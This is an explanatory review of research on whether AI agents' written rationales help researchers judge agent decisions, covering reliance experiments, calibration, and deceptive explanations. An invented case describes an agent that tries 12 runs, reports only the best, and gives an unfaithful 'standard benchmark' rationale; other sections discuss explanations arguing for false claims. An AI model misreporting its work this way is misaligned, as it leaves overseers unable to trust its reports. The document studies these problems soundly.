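# AI-written rationales and decision summaries as a way to keep researchers informed

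## What are AI-written rationales, and what would it mean for them to inform a researcher?

An AI-written rationale is an AI system's written explanation of why it made a choice, such as which benchmark (a standard set of test problems) to use in an experiment. Rationales matter because AI agents, programs in which a language model runs code, edits files and searches for information with little supervision, do a growing share of the work in machine-learning research. An agent running an experiment makes many small choices on its own, such as which data to leave out, how many times to repeat a run and when to stop. The researcher who assigned the task often learns of these choices only afterwards, by reading what the agent wrote about them. Reading this explanation may inform the researcher, but it may also make them more confident without informing them.

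*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes how this already happens in software work. A developer gives a task to a coding agent, leaves, and returns to a message about the files it edited and the tests it ran. The developer reads the message, perhaps looks at the changed code, and moves on to something else. The paper notes that research on trust in automation developed around displays that a designer had chosen and could vary. A language-model agent instead writes the display used to supervise it.

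The laboratories' own figures give an idea of the scale. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Bloomberg, September 2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had over 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August. By the company's measure, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from below 1% in February. "Leads" is level AL4 on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at this level can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified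 pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.

These are companies' rough measurements of themselves. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's November 2026 findings that human researchers remain in control and that much of the acceleration comes from their use of AI as an assistant. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic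 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

People still direct the work at both companies. OpenAI writes that its staff set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. But judging a result requires some knowledge of how the agent obtained it, and with three days of agent work for each day of human work, few people can watch the agents work.

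### The texts and the log

An agent produces several kinds of text. Before acting, it may write a plan of what it intends to do, as a structured task list, in ordinary prose, or both. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the two forms across 535 coding sessions that contained both, and found an average overlap (F1 score) of only 0.275, where 1 means full agreement. Agents tend to write the task list early, in the terms of the user's request, and the prose plan later, after reading the code. Between actions, an agent may also write a running commentary, with remarks such as "the test failed, so I will try a smaller batch".

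The chain of thought is the text that a model produces on the way to a decision, before it gives its answer, whereas it writes a rationale for a reader. Users may see little of the chain of thought. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found such text in only 670 of the 5,851 sessions they analysed. Its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the software had stored summaries instead of the reasoning itself.

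A rationale can be a single sentence, such as "I evaluated on this benchmark because earlier papers use it." A decision summary is a short account of the choices made in a piece of work and the reasons given for them. A work report is the message an agent writes at the end of a task, describing what it did and the results. It may include rationales, or it may only list files and test results.

The execution log differs from all of these because the surrounding software writes it, not the agent. It records each action (such as a file read or a script run) and its result as the action occurs. A reader can therefore check the agent's account of events against the log. A report is accurate if the log supports its claims about actions and results.

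An agent's reasons are harder to check than its actions. A log may show that the agent ran a certain benchmark, but not why. A rationale is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the decision. Testing this requires more than reading the log, such as changing the circumstances and seeing whether the choice changes too. A rationale is plausible if it sounds convincing to a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

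### Why people read them anyway

The simplest argument for rationales is that people don't have time to review everything agents do. The sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's corpus contain 355,942 actions, or about 65 for each session in which the agent acted. OpenAI reports that a rising number of its researchers run four or more agents at once, and a researcher who returned to four sessions of that length would have about 260 log entries to read, each with its output. At Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review had become the bottleneck by June 2026. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, meaning that when one stage of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining stage limits the whole process.

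Mint reports that an automated safety-monitoring system at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Checking research is a different job from safety monitoring, but both are short of human readers.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. In practice, the alternative to reading a rationale is often to look at the result and glance at the code, so it would be unfair to compare a person who reads a rationale with an ideal reviewer who reads the whole log.

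A rationale also gives readers a claim they can dispute, which they would not get from even a patient reading of the log. If an agent writes that it chose a benchmark because the field treats it as standard, a colleague can reply that the field dropped it two years ago. With only a score, the colleague would have no stated reason to challenge. This benefit does not depend entirely on the rationale being faithful. Even if the agent actually picked the benchmark because it came first in a folder, the stated reason might still be a good one, and a reader could assess it as an argument, much as a judge can assess a legal argument without asking why the lawyer made it.

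An unfaithful rationale may still help a reader decide whether this choice was right, but it doesn't help them predict what the agent will do next time, when a different benchmark comes first in the folder.

### Being informed and feeling informed

Being informed is better defined by what a researcher can do after reading a rationale than by whether they feel informed, since almost any fluent account can produce that feeling. An informed researcher can say what the agent decided and which alternatives it passed over, predict what it would do in a similar case, and spot a wrong decision. How well an explanation helps someone make such predictions is called its simulatability.

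A researcher can have one of these abilities without the others. One may remember that the agent discarded 40 data points as outliers but fail to see that those points were the interesting ones. Another may correctly predict that the agent will always discard such points without realizing that this is bad practice. Finding the error matters most when a researcher is deciding whether to publish a result, while prediction matters more when deciding what to delegate next.

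Research on how people use AI advice has terms that partly describe what it means for a rationale to inform a researcher. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, separates trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, the observable behaviour of accepting or rejecting its advice. Overreliance is accepting an AI output or decision that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both, which requires the person to tell right from wrong outputs. The review also cites recent evidence that measurements of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A researcher's statement that a summary was clear and helpful is therefore weak evidence about what the researcher can now do.

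Confidence needs its own measure, calibration, which is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. A reviewer who is 90% sure of each of 100 judgments and right about 90 of them is well calibrated. If a rationale raises the reviewer's confidence to 95% but the number of correct judgments stays the same, the reviewer is less well calibrated, even though they may feel better informed.

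A rationale informs a reader only if it is accurate about the decision and the reader takes it in. Either condition can fail while the other holds. A log may record every event correctly and go unread, while a clear paragraph may give a false reason that better writing only makes easier to absorb. Both failures are real possibilities, since agents' reports omit most of their actions and models' stated reasons can differ from their actual ones. They also need different remedies, because a better layout can help a reader who would skim past the important line of a truthful text but can't correct a false reason.

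### An invented example: 100 decisions

Suppose an AI agent makes 100 decisions during a project, 80 sound and 20 flawed, and a reviewer must accept or reject each one. The numbers below are invented, and compare the same reviewer's results with the decisions alone and with a rationale attached to each.

| | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decisions accepted (of 80) | 66 | 76 |
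| Flawed decisions accepted (of 20) | 12 | 16 |
| Flawed decisions caught (of 20) | 8 | 4 |
| Correct judgments (of 100) | 74 | 80 |

The rationales improve overall accuracy, raising correct judgments from 74 to 80. The gain comes entirely from sound decisions that the reviewer used to reject and now accepts, which reduces under-reliance from 14 cases to 4. But the reviewer also catches fewer flaws, 4 instead of 8, which increases overreliance from 12 cases to 16.

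A reviewer who accepted all 100 decisions without reading anything would also make 80 correct judgments. Raees and Papangelis warn more generally that when a system is usually right, people can score well by complying with it, so their accuracy is poor evidence of whether they can tell good advice from bad.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose rejecting a sound decision does 1 unit of harm, perhaps an hour of needless rework, and accepting a flawed one does *c* units. The total harm is then 14 + 12*c* without rationales and 4 + 16*c* with them, so rationales reduce it when *c* is below 2.5. If *c* is higher, as it might be when later experiments build on a flawed experiment, the reviewer would have done better without them.

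These numbers also give the reviewer no reason to be more confident in accepted decisions after reading the rationales. Without rationales, 66 of the 78 accepted decisions (85%) were sound. With rationales, 76 of 92 (83%) were sound.

### A second invented case: 12 runs and one reason

In the example of the 100 decisions, the problem is on the reader's side, but the text itself can also have problems. In another invented case, a researcher asks an agent to test whether a new training method improves a model's reasoning. The agent tries four benchmarks with three values of one adjustable parameter for each, making 12 combinations. It reports only the combination with the largest improvement and writes that it chose the benchmark "because it is standard".

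The run took place, the score matches the log, and every other claim in the report about actions and results may also be accurate. The stated reason is plausible, and the benchmark may well be standard. But the rationale is faithful only if it describes what led the agent to choose that benchmark. If the agent would have reported whichever benchmark showed the largest gain, it made the choice based on the score rather than the stated reason.

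A researcher who doesn't know about the other 11 runs will also read the reported score as much stronger evidence than it is. Suppose the method does nothing, and each combination has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. If the runs were independent, the chance that at least one of the 12 would show an improvement would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Runs that share a benchmark are not fully independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5% unless the runs nearly duplicated one another.

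This researcher can name the benchmark but doesn't know that the agent tried three others. The researcher would predict that the agent will use the same standard benchmark on the next project, which would be wrong if the agent chooses benchmarks by their scores. The researcher would probably also accept the result. Now suppose the agent discloses all 12 runs in the fourth paragraph of a long report, but the researcher has three other agents waiting and reads only the first paragraph. The researcher would still believe that the agent ran one test, even though the truth is in the report.

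## Do explanations help people tell right AI decisions from wrong ones?

Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether explanations help people spot bad AI advice, mostly on tasks far smaller than a research project. In the standard experiment, participants see a problem, such as a product review to classify as positive or negative, and an AI system's answer, then give their own final answer. Some participants see only the AI's answer, often with a confidence score, which is the system's estimate of how likely it is to be right. Others also see an explanation, and another group usually works without AI.

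The experimenters know the correct answers, so they can score people separately on the problems the AI got right and the problems it got wrong. If an explanation leads people to accept more of the AI's wrong answers as well as more of its right ones, as in the invented example of the 100 decisions, it has made them more compliant without helping them tell which answers are right.

Even these separate scores can mislead. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that the usual scoring counts a person who accepts a wrong answer as overrelying even if that person would have made the same mistake alone. Experimenters can address this by asking for an answer both before and after showing the AI's advice. They can then measure how often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's right answer, and how often people who start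 out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. Many experiments collect only the final answer, so their overreliance figures include some errors that the AI didn't cause.

### When people and AI are equally accurate

By 2020, many papers had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in the studies they reviewed was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI's advice, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

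Bansal and colleagues therefore chose problems on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks, and about 100 people in each condition passed the screening. One task was to judge whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, and another was to do the same for 50 book reviews. The AI was right 84% of the time on these tasks. The third was to answer 20 logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI got 65% of these right, and people in a pilot study got 67%. On the review tasks, participants earned a bonus if they scored above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

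For the reviews, the explanations highlighted the words or sentences that contributed most to the AI's answer. The LSAT explanations were closer to the rationales that agents write. One of the researchers wrote up to two sentences in support of each possible answer, using the preparation book for the correct answer and inventing arguments in the same tone for the others. Participants could therefore read a short, competent argument for the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

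On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score got 89%. Those who also saw an explanation of the answer got 88%, which was not significantly different. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the book reviews or the LSAT questions either.

On the beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw an explanation did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved performance by 5% compared with confidence scores when the AI was wrong. Most people could classify those particular reviews correctly on their own. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

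They also tried an adaptive explanation, which argued for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on the problems where it was unsure, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. People could doubt the AI's answer without knowing the right one, and when the AI was confident and wrong, the explanation argued only for the wrong answer.

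Participants found the explanations more helpful than their results justified. On the LSAT, 63% of those who saw adaptive explanations said the AI's help was useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only confidence scores, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Among LSAT participants whose written comments were sampled, only 2% described using an explanation to check the AI's reasoning.

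### Accepting the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the LSAT data, points to a problem other than the excessive trust these results seem to show. It defines reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from their own. A person can lose points by having the wrong reliance level, or by following the AI in the wrong cases even if the level is reasonable.

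Suppose, for example, that a person and an AI disagree on 10 questions, and the AI is right on 6 and the person on 4. Someone who always knew whom to follow would score 10, and someone who always followed the AI would score 6. If the person follows the AI on 7 questions, including 5 of the 6 where it is right, they score 7. The best possible score from following the AI exactly 7 times is 9.

Guo and colleagues measure each loss as a share of the possible gain from combining the two sources of answers. In this example, the best possible score (*R*) is 10, the best score at the person's own reliance level (*M*) is 9, the person's actual score (*B*) is 7, and the score from always following the better source (*R*₀) is 6. The reliance loss is (*R* − *M*)/(*R* − *R*₀) = 1/4, or 25%. The discrimination loss is (*M* − *B*)/(*R* − *R*₀) = 2/4, or 50%. This person follows the AI slightly too often,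 but loses more by following it on the wrong questions.

In the LSAT data, people followed the AI more often than was best, but this caused very little loss. Nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind. The benchmark is demanding because the main analysis gives the ideal decision-maker hindsight about which answers were right, although a more cautious version led to the same conclusions. The framework also requires knowing what each person would have answered unaided, but Bansal and colleagues' participants saw the AI's answer from the start.

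If the same is true of research, telling researchers to be more sceptical of their agents would do little good. They would reject more of the agents' decisions without getting better at telling good ones from bad. An explanation would need to help them judge the particular decision.

### What the averages across studies show

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations.

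The authors then looked for features of the experiments that went with larger or smaller effects. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison. The authors suggest that researchers may wish to focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

This is good evidence that adding explanations doesn't reliably improve overall performance. It is weaker evidence that explanations do nothing, because a single score per condition would not show effects that cancel out. In Bansal and colleagues' beer and LSAT tasks, for example, explanations improved people's performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong.

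Whether people or the AI were better at the task did matter. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments that used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy. People who scored 55% alone at detecting fake hotel reviews reached 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own score. People who scored 81% alone at classifying birds reached 90% with the AI. The authors hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. A researcher may therefore judge an agent's choices well in their own specialty and badly outside it, even when the rationales are equally clear.

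*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) later re-analysed the same studies, separating experiments that told participants the correct answer after each problem from those that did not. When people got explanations without this feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When they got both, the combination tended to do better (*g* = 0.3), but the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative.

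Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. None of the experiments they analyzed varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies could account for the pattern. Only 24 of the 370 effect sizes came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. Feedback also isn't always enough. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants learned whether they were right after every problem and still gained nothing from explanations beyond what confidence scores gave them. Researchers usually get less feedback than this, and may not learn that an agent's choice was a mistake until months later, if at all.

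Most of the 2024 evidence came from older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) extended the work to 420 papers on generative AI. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (*p* = 0.002). *AutoAnalysis* reports no such link for the comparison with the better of the two.

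The new link is difficult to interpret, because explanations would also improve on the results of people working alone if they simply persuaded people to copy a more accurate AI. The link comes from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the number of features tested. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the authors' own final checks covered 30 papers at each stage.

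### Explanations that let people check the answer

These averages combine explanations that serve very different purposes. Fok and Weld (2023) synthesize the earlier experiments in *In Search of Verifiability* and argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that the maze has a way out, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws a route, the person can check whether the route crosses a wall, which takes far less work than finding one.

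Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking one is quick. A failed check rules out only the solution that was checked. If the drawn route crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out.

Unlike the route, most explanations in the literature describe what the AI took into account. Examples are a highlighted phrase in a review and a list of the factors that most influenced a prediction about a criminal defendant. The reader can see these and still have no way of telling whether the answer is right.

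Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from published studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people also did so when given only the AI's answers and confidence scores. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were published, so the pattern fits their theory but isn't an independent test of it.

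Fok and Weld's sorting also gives some hope for written rationales. Seven of the 29 results involved explanations in prose, and four of these let the reader verify the AI's answer, two of them through an interactive exchange. Their example of a checkable text is a passage from a trusted source that contains the answer to a factual question. The reader can check the answer against the passage without knowing how the AI found it.

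For this reason, Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. They accept that faithful explanations may help with other tasks, such as finding faults in a system or predicting how it will behave in new situations.

### The cost of checking

People may not check an AI's explanation even when they can. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that this is often a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. People weigh the effort of checking against the expected benefit, and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worthwhile.

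Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *p*, accepting a wrong decision wastes *L* minutes, and a check takes *k* minutes and always reveals an error. Checking is worthwhile when *k* is less than *pL*. If one decision in five is wrong and a mistake wastes an hour, a check is worthwhile if it takes less than 12 minutes. If only one in 20 is wrong, the limit falls to 3 minutes. As AI systems become more reliable, an explanation must therefore shorten the check further to make it worthwhile.

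This account suggests why explanations often failed in earlier experiments. Reading and assessing an argument about an LSAT question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so the explanation saves the reader little effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance if the task were harder or the explanation easier to check.

They tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. When the AI was wrong, the explanation showed a path that went through a wall. Participants got feedback during training but not in the main part of the experiment.

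In the first study, with 340 people, some participants saw only the recommended exit and others also saw the path highlighted on the maze. On small (10 × 10) and medium (25 × 25) mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance, although the authors had expected it to help on the medium ones. On large (50 × 50) mazes, which took much more work to solve alone, it reduced overreliance.

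The second study is the most relevant to AI-written rationales, because it varied how hard the explanation was to check. Some participants saw the highlighted path, while others got the same path as a written list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up", and had to match each word to a step on the maze to check it. Participants overrelied more with written explanations than with highlights, even though both contained the information needed to catch the error. In another study, people overrelied less when they earned more for correct answers, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

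Research rationales are also prose. To check the sentence "I removed the failed runs before averaging", a researcher has to find the runs, see which ones the agent removed and work out whether they had really failed. Good prose may well be easier to check than a list of maze directions, which is unusually awkward to read. But the directions always described the AI's path accurately, including any wall it went through, whereas an agent's rationale can leave out the step where it went wrong.

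### Text and highlights with a language model

A more recent experiment, *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), compared written reasons with highlights on a task closer to everyday judgment. Forty-seven trained tutors and 48 crowd workers decided whether a tutor's comment to a student was effective praise. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 supplied the answers and explanations. Each participant judged 20 comments under each of five displays. Four of the displays included AI advice, which was wrong on 4 of the 20 comments in each. The table gives participants' error rates separately for comments the AI got right and comments it got wrong.

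| Display | Errors when the AI was wrong: tutors | Errors when the AI was wrong: crowd workers | Errors when the AI was right: tutors | Errors when the AI was right: crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice shown | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| AI's answer only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Answer and highlights | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Answer and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
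| Answer, highlights and written reasons | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

Written reasons significantly increased overreliance (*p* = 0.004), while highlights did not (*p* = 0.48). Compared with showing the AI's answer alone, written reasons increased overreliance by 9 percentage points among tutors and about 4 among crowd workers. The average increase was about 6 points across both groups and across displays with and without highlights. Written reasons also significantly reduced underreliance, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. Five years earlier, Bansal and colleagues had also found that explanations increased overreliance and reduced underreliance on LSAT questions, though a person had written those explanations.

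The 9-point increase is modest. With four AI errors per display, it amounts to about one additional accepted error for every three tutors. Much of the overreliance had causes other than the explanations. People got about half of these comments wrong without any advice, and seeing the AI's wrong answer with no explanation raised the error rate by 14 points for tutors and 22 for crowd workers.

The cost-benefit account doesn't fully explain why people did worse with written reasons. They spent more time on each decision, with the tutors' average rising from 5.9 to 10.3 seconds, and still accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. If they had skipped the text, the two groups should have done about equally well. The text may have persuaded some of them, which raises the separate question of how an explanation's length and fluency affect confidence.

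Highlights reduced overreliance in the large mazes but not in the tutoring task. In a maze, people can see from the highlighted path whether the exit is right. In the tutoring task, GPT-4 highlighted the phrases it classified as meeting the standard for good praise, and participants still had to decide whether they did. A highlight may be quicker to take in than a paragraph, but it helps people catch errors only if it gives them a check that a wrong answer would fail.

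An explanation can make an AI easier to understand without helping people judge when to rely on it. Casolin and colleagues gave 274 people AI advice with no explanation, with the most important features marked, with similar examples, or with both features and examples. None of the explanations improved reliance compared with advice alone. People relied more on wrong advice when the explanation included examples, even though examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

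### The condition that best fits the results

Explanations seem to help people tell right decisions from wrong ones when they provide a check that takes less effort than redoing the work and that a wrong decision would probably fail. The explanations for the large mazes provided such a check, but the LSAT arguments did not, because someone could write a plausible argument for any of the answers, and judging it took as much thought as the question itself. The book reviews show that people can sometimes catch errors without such a check if they can easily do the task themselves.

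The best direct evidence for the condition comes from mazes, which have a single right answer and obvious errors. Many research decisions have neither. For example, whether a benchmark suits a hypothesis is partly a matter of judgment, and no explanation can make that as easy to check as a path through a maze.

Some rationales come close to letting a researcher verify the decision. For example, an agent might write that it excluded 40 readings because the sensor had recorded temperatures below absolute zero, and name the file. A researcher can open the file, and if the temperatures are ordinary, the agent's reason was wrong. The statement "I chose this benchmark because it is standard" may be just as quick to check, but checking it wouldn't show whether the agent had run only that benchmark or tried four and kept the one with the best score.

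## Does a well-written explanation make readers more confident than they should be?

Two researchers may both accept an agent's choice of benchmark, one with 60% confidence and the other with 95%. Probably only the first will check the log before building on the result. The experiments on reliance mostly recorded whether people accepted an AI's answer, so they reveal little about this difference. In other experiments, people reported how sure they felt after reading an explanation, and a few experiments tested how much people had learned.

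### Readers' confidence and the model's confidence

A language model assigns probabilities to possible pieces of text, so when it picks one of four answers, researchers can treat the probability it gave that answer as its confidence. Readers usually see only the answer and the text supporting it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how far readers' confidence differs from the model's.

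The study's 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some got multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2. Others got trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

The authors scored confidence in two ways. Expected calibration error groups answers by how confident the person was, and compares average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

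ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group *m* and N is the total. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in each of 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 60% confident in each of another 40, of which 22 are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20. The other score, discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. A reader who says "50%" every time, when half the answers are right, has no calibration error but can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

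In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. The models' own confidence scored about 0.75 for discrimination between right and wrong answers on the multiple-choice questions and 0.78 on the trivia, while the readers' confidence scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The readers' calibration error was also much higher than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right.

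The choice of questions may have exaggerated the overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Anyone used to a more reliable chatbot would probably have guessed too high. But the choice of questions doesn't explain the poor discrimination, which depends only on how people ranked the answers.

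In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. The shortest versions, with a median of 9 words, only stated an answer and a level of certainty, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The longest had medians of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Readers were more confident with short explanations than with the bare statements, and most confident with long explanations. Discrimination, which is how well readers could tell right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured there being no difference.

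People were also less confident when the text began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence. They used two thresholds to assign "not sure" to low model probabilities, "somewhat sure" to middling ones and "sure" to high ones, then kept only the responses in which a participant had happened to see the matching version. In these responses, readers' calibration and discrimination both moved closer to the model's.

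This was a simulation, because no group of readers saw only matched explanations. Readers who did might learn that the wording was informative and give it more weight, or they might stop noticing it. Matching also did not improve the participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions. They could tell when to doubt the model but rarely knew the right answer. A researcher who doubts an agent's decision has more options, such as opening the log or repeating the run.

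Hedged wording can also come with a bad reason for the doubt. The researchers had instructed the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure in these versions. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that they would have the same velocity. When instructed to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

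### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared the effects of explanations and links to sources. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question was hard enough that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered it correctly. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Its answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. Participants then gave their own answers and rated their confidence in them from 1 to 7.

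| What came with the AI's answer | Confidence, AI right | Confidence, AI wrong | Correct answers, AI right | Correct answers, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.55 | 4.92 | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 5.26 | 5.47 | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 5.50 | 5.43 | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 5.83 | 5.61 | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more confident both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Averaged over both cases, an explanation raised confidence by 0.63 points and accuracy from 44.5% to 47.7%. Sources raised confidence slightly more, by 0.73 points, but raised accuracy to 52.6%. The added confidence was therefore better justified with sources, although people were still often sure of wrong answers.

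Participants also rated how well Theta justified its answers. Explanations of right answers scored 5.52 out of 7, and explanations of wrong answers scored 5.51. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its utility, meaning whether it helps people achieve their goal. Theta's explanations of wrong answers were as plausible as its explanations of right ones, but people were less accurate with them than with no explanation.

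Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask. When it added an explanation, 27.6% did. If researchers react the same way, a rationale could keep them from looking into a result they would otherwise have questioned.

People clicked a link in only about a quarter of the cases where Theta provided them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. The presence of links may therefore account for much of the added confidence. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. But participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have already been more careful. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of sources an AI supplies.

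Some explanations contradicted themselves. On the Brazil question, Theta wrongly answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at about half. Participants still agreed with Theta's wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations were inconsistent, and Kim and colleagues hadn't planned the inconsistencies, so other features of those three questions may have contributed to the difference.

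### Explanations of false claims

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of explanations that argue for something false. In the study, 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). They then saw an AI's verdict on the headline, with or without an explanation, and could change their rating. To produce the false explanations, the researchers had GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because..." for false headlines, then selected from the results.

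In an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. The explanation accounted for about 30% of the total shift in both cases.

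Danry and colleagues also found that false explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. False explanations aren't necessarily more persuasive, because someone who already leans towards the truth has further to move when the AI argues the other way. The ratings also measure belief in a headline, which is related to how sure people are of their judgment but isn't the same.

When a false explanation's stated reason didn't logically support its verdict, readers' belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower. Together with Kim and colleagues' result on contradictions, this suggests that readers catch some errors that are visible in the text. They would have no such clue in the earlier invented example, because the agent's account was coherent but left out 11 of the 12 runs.

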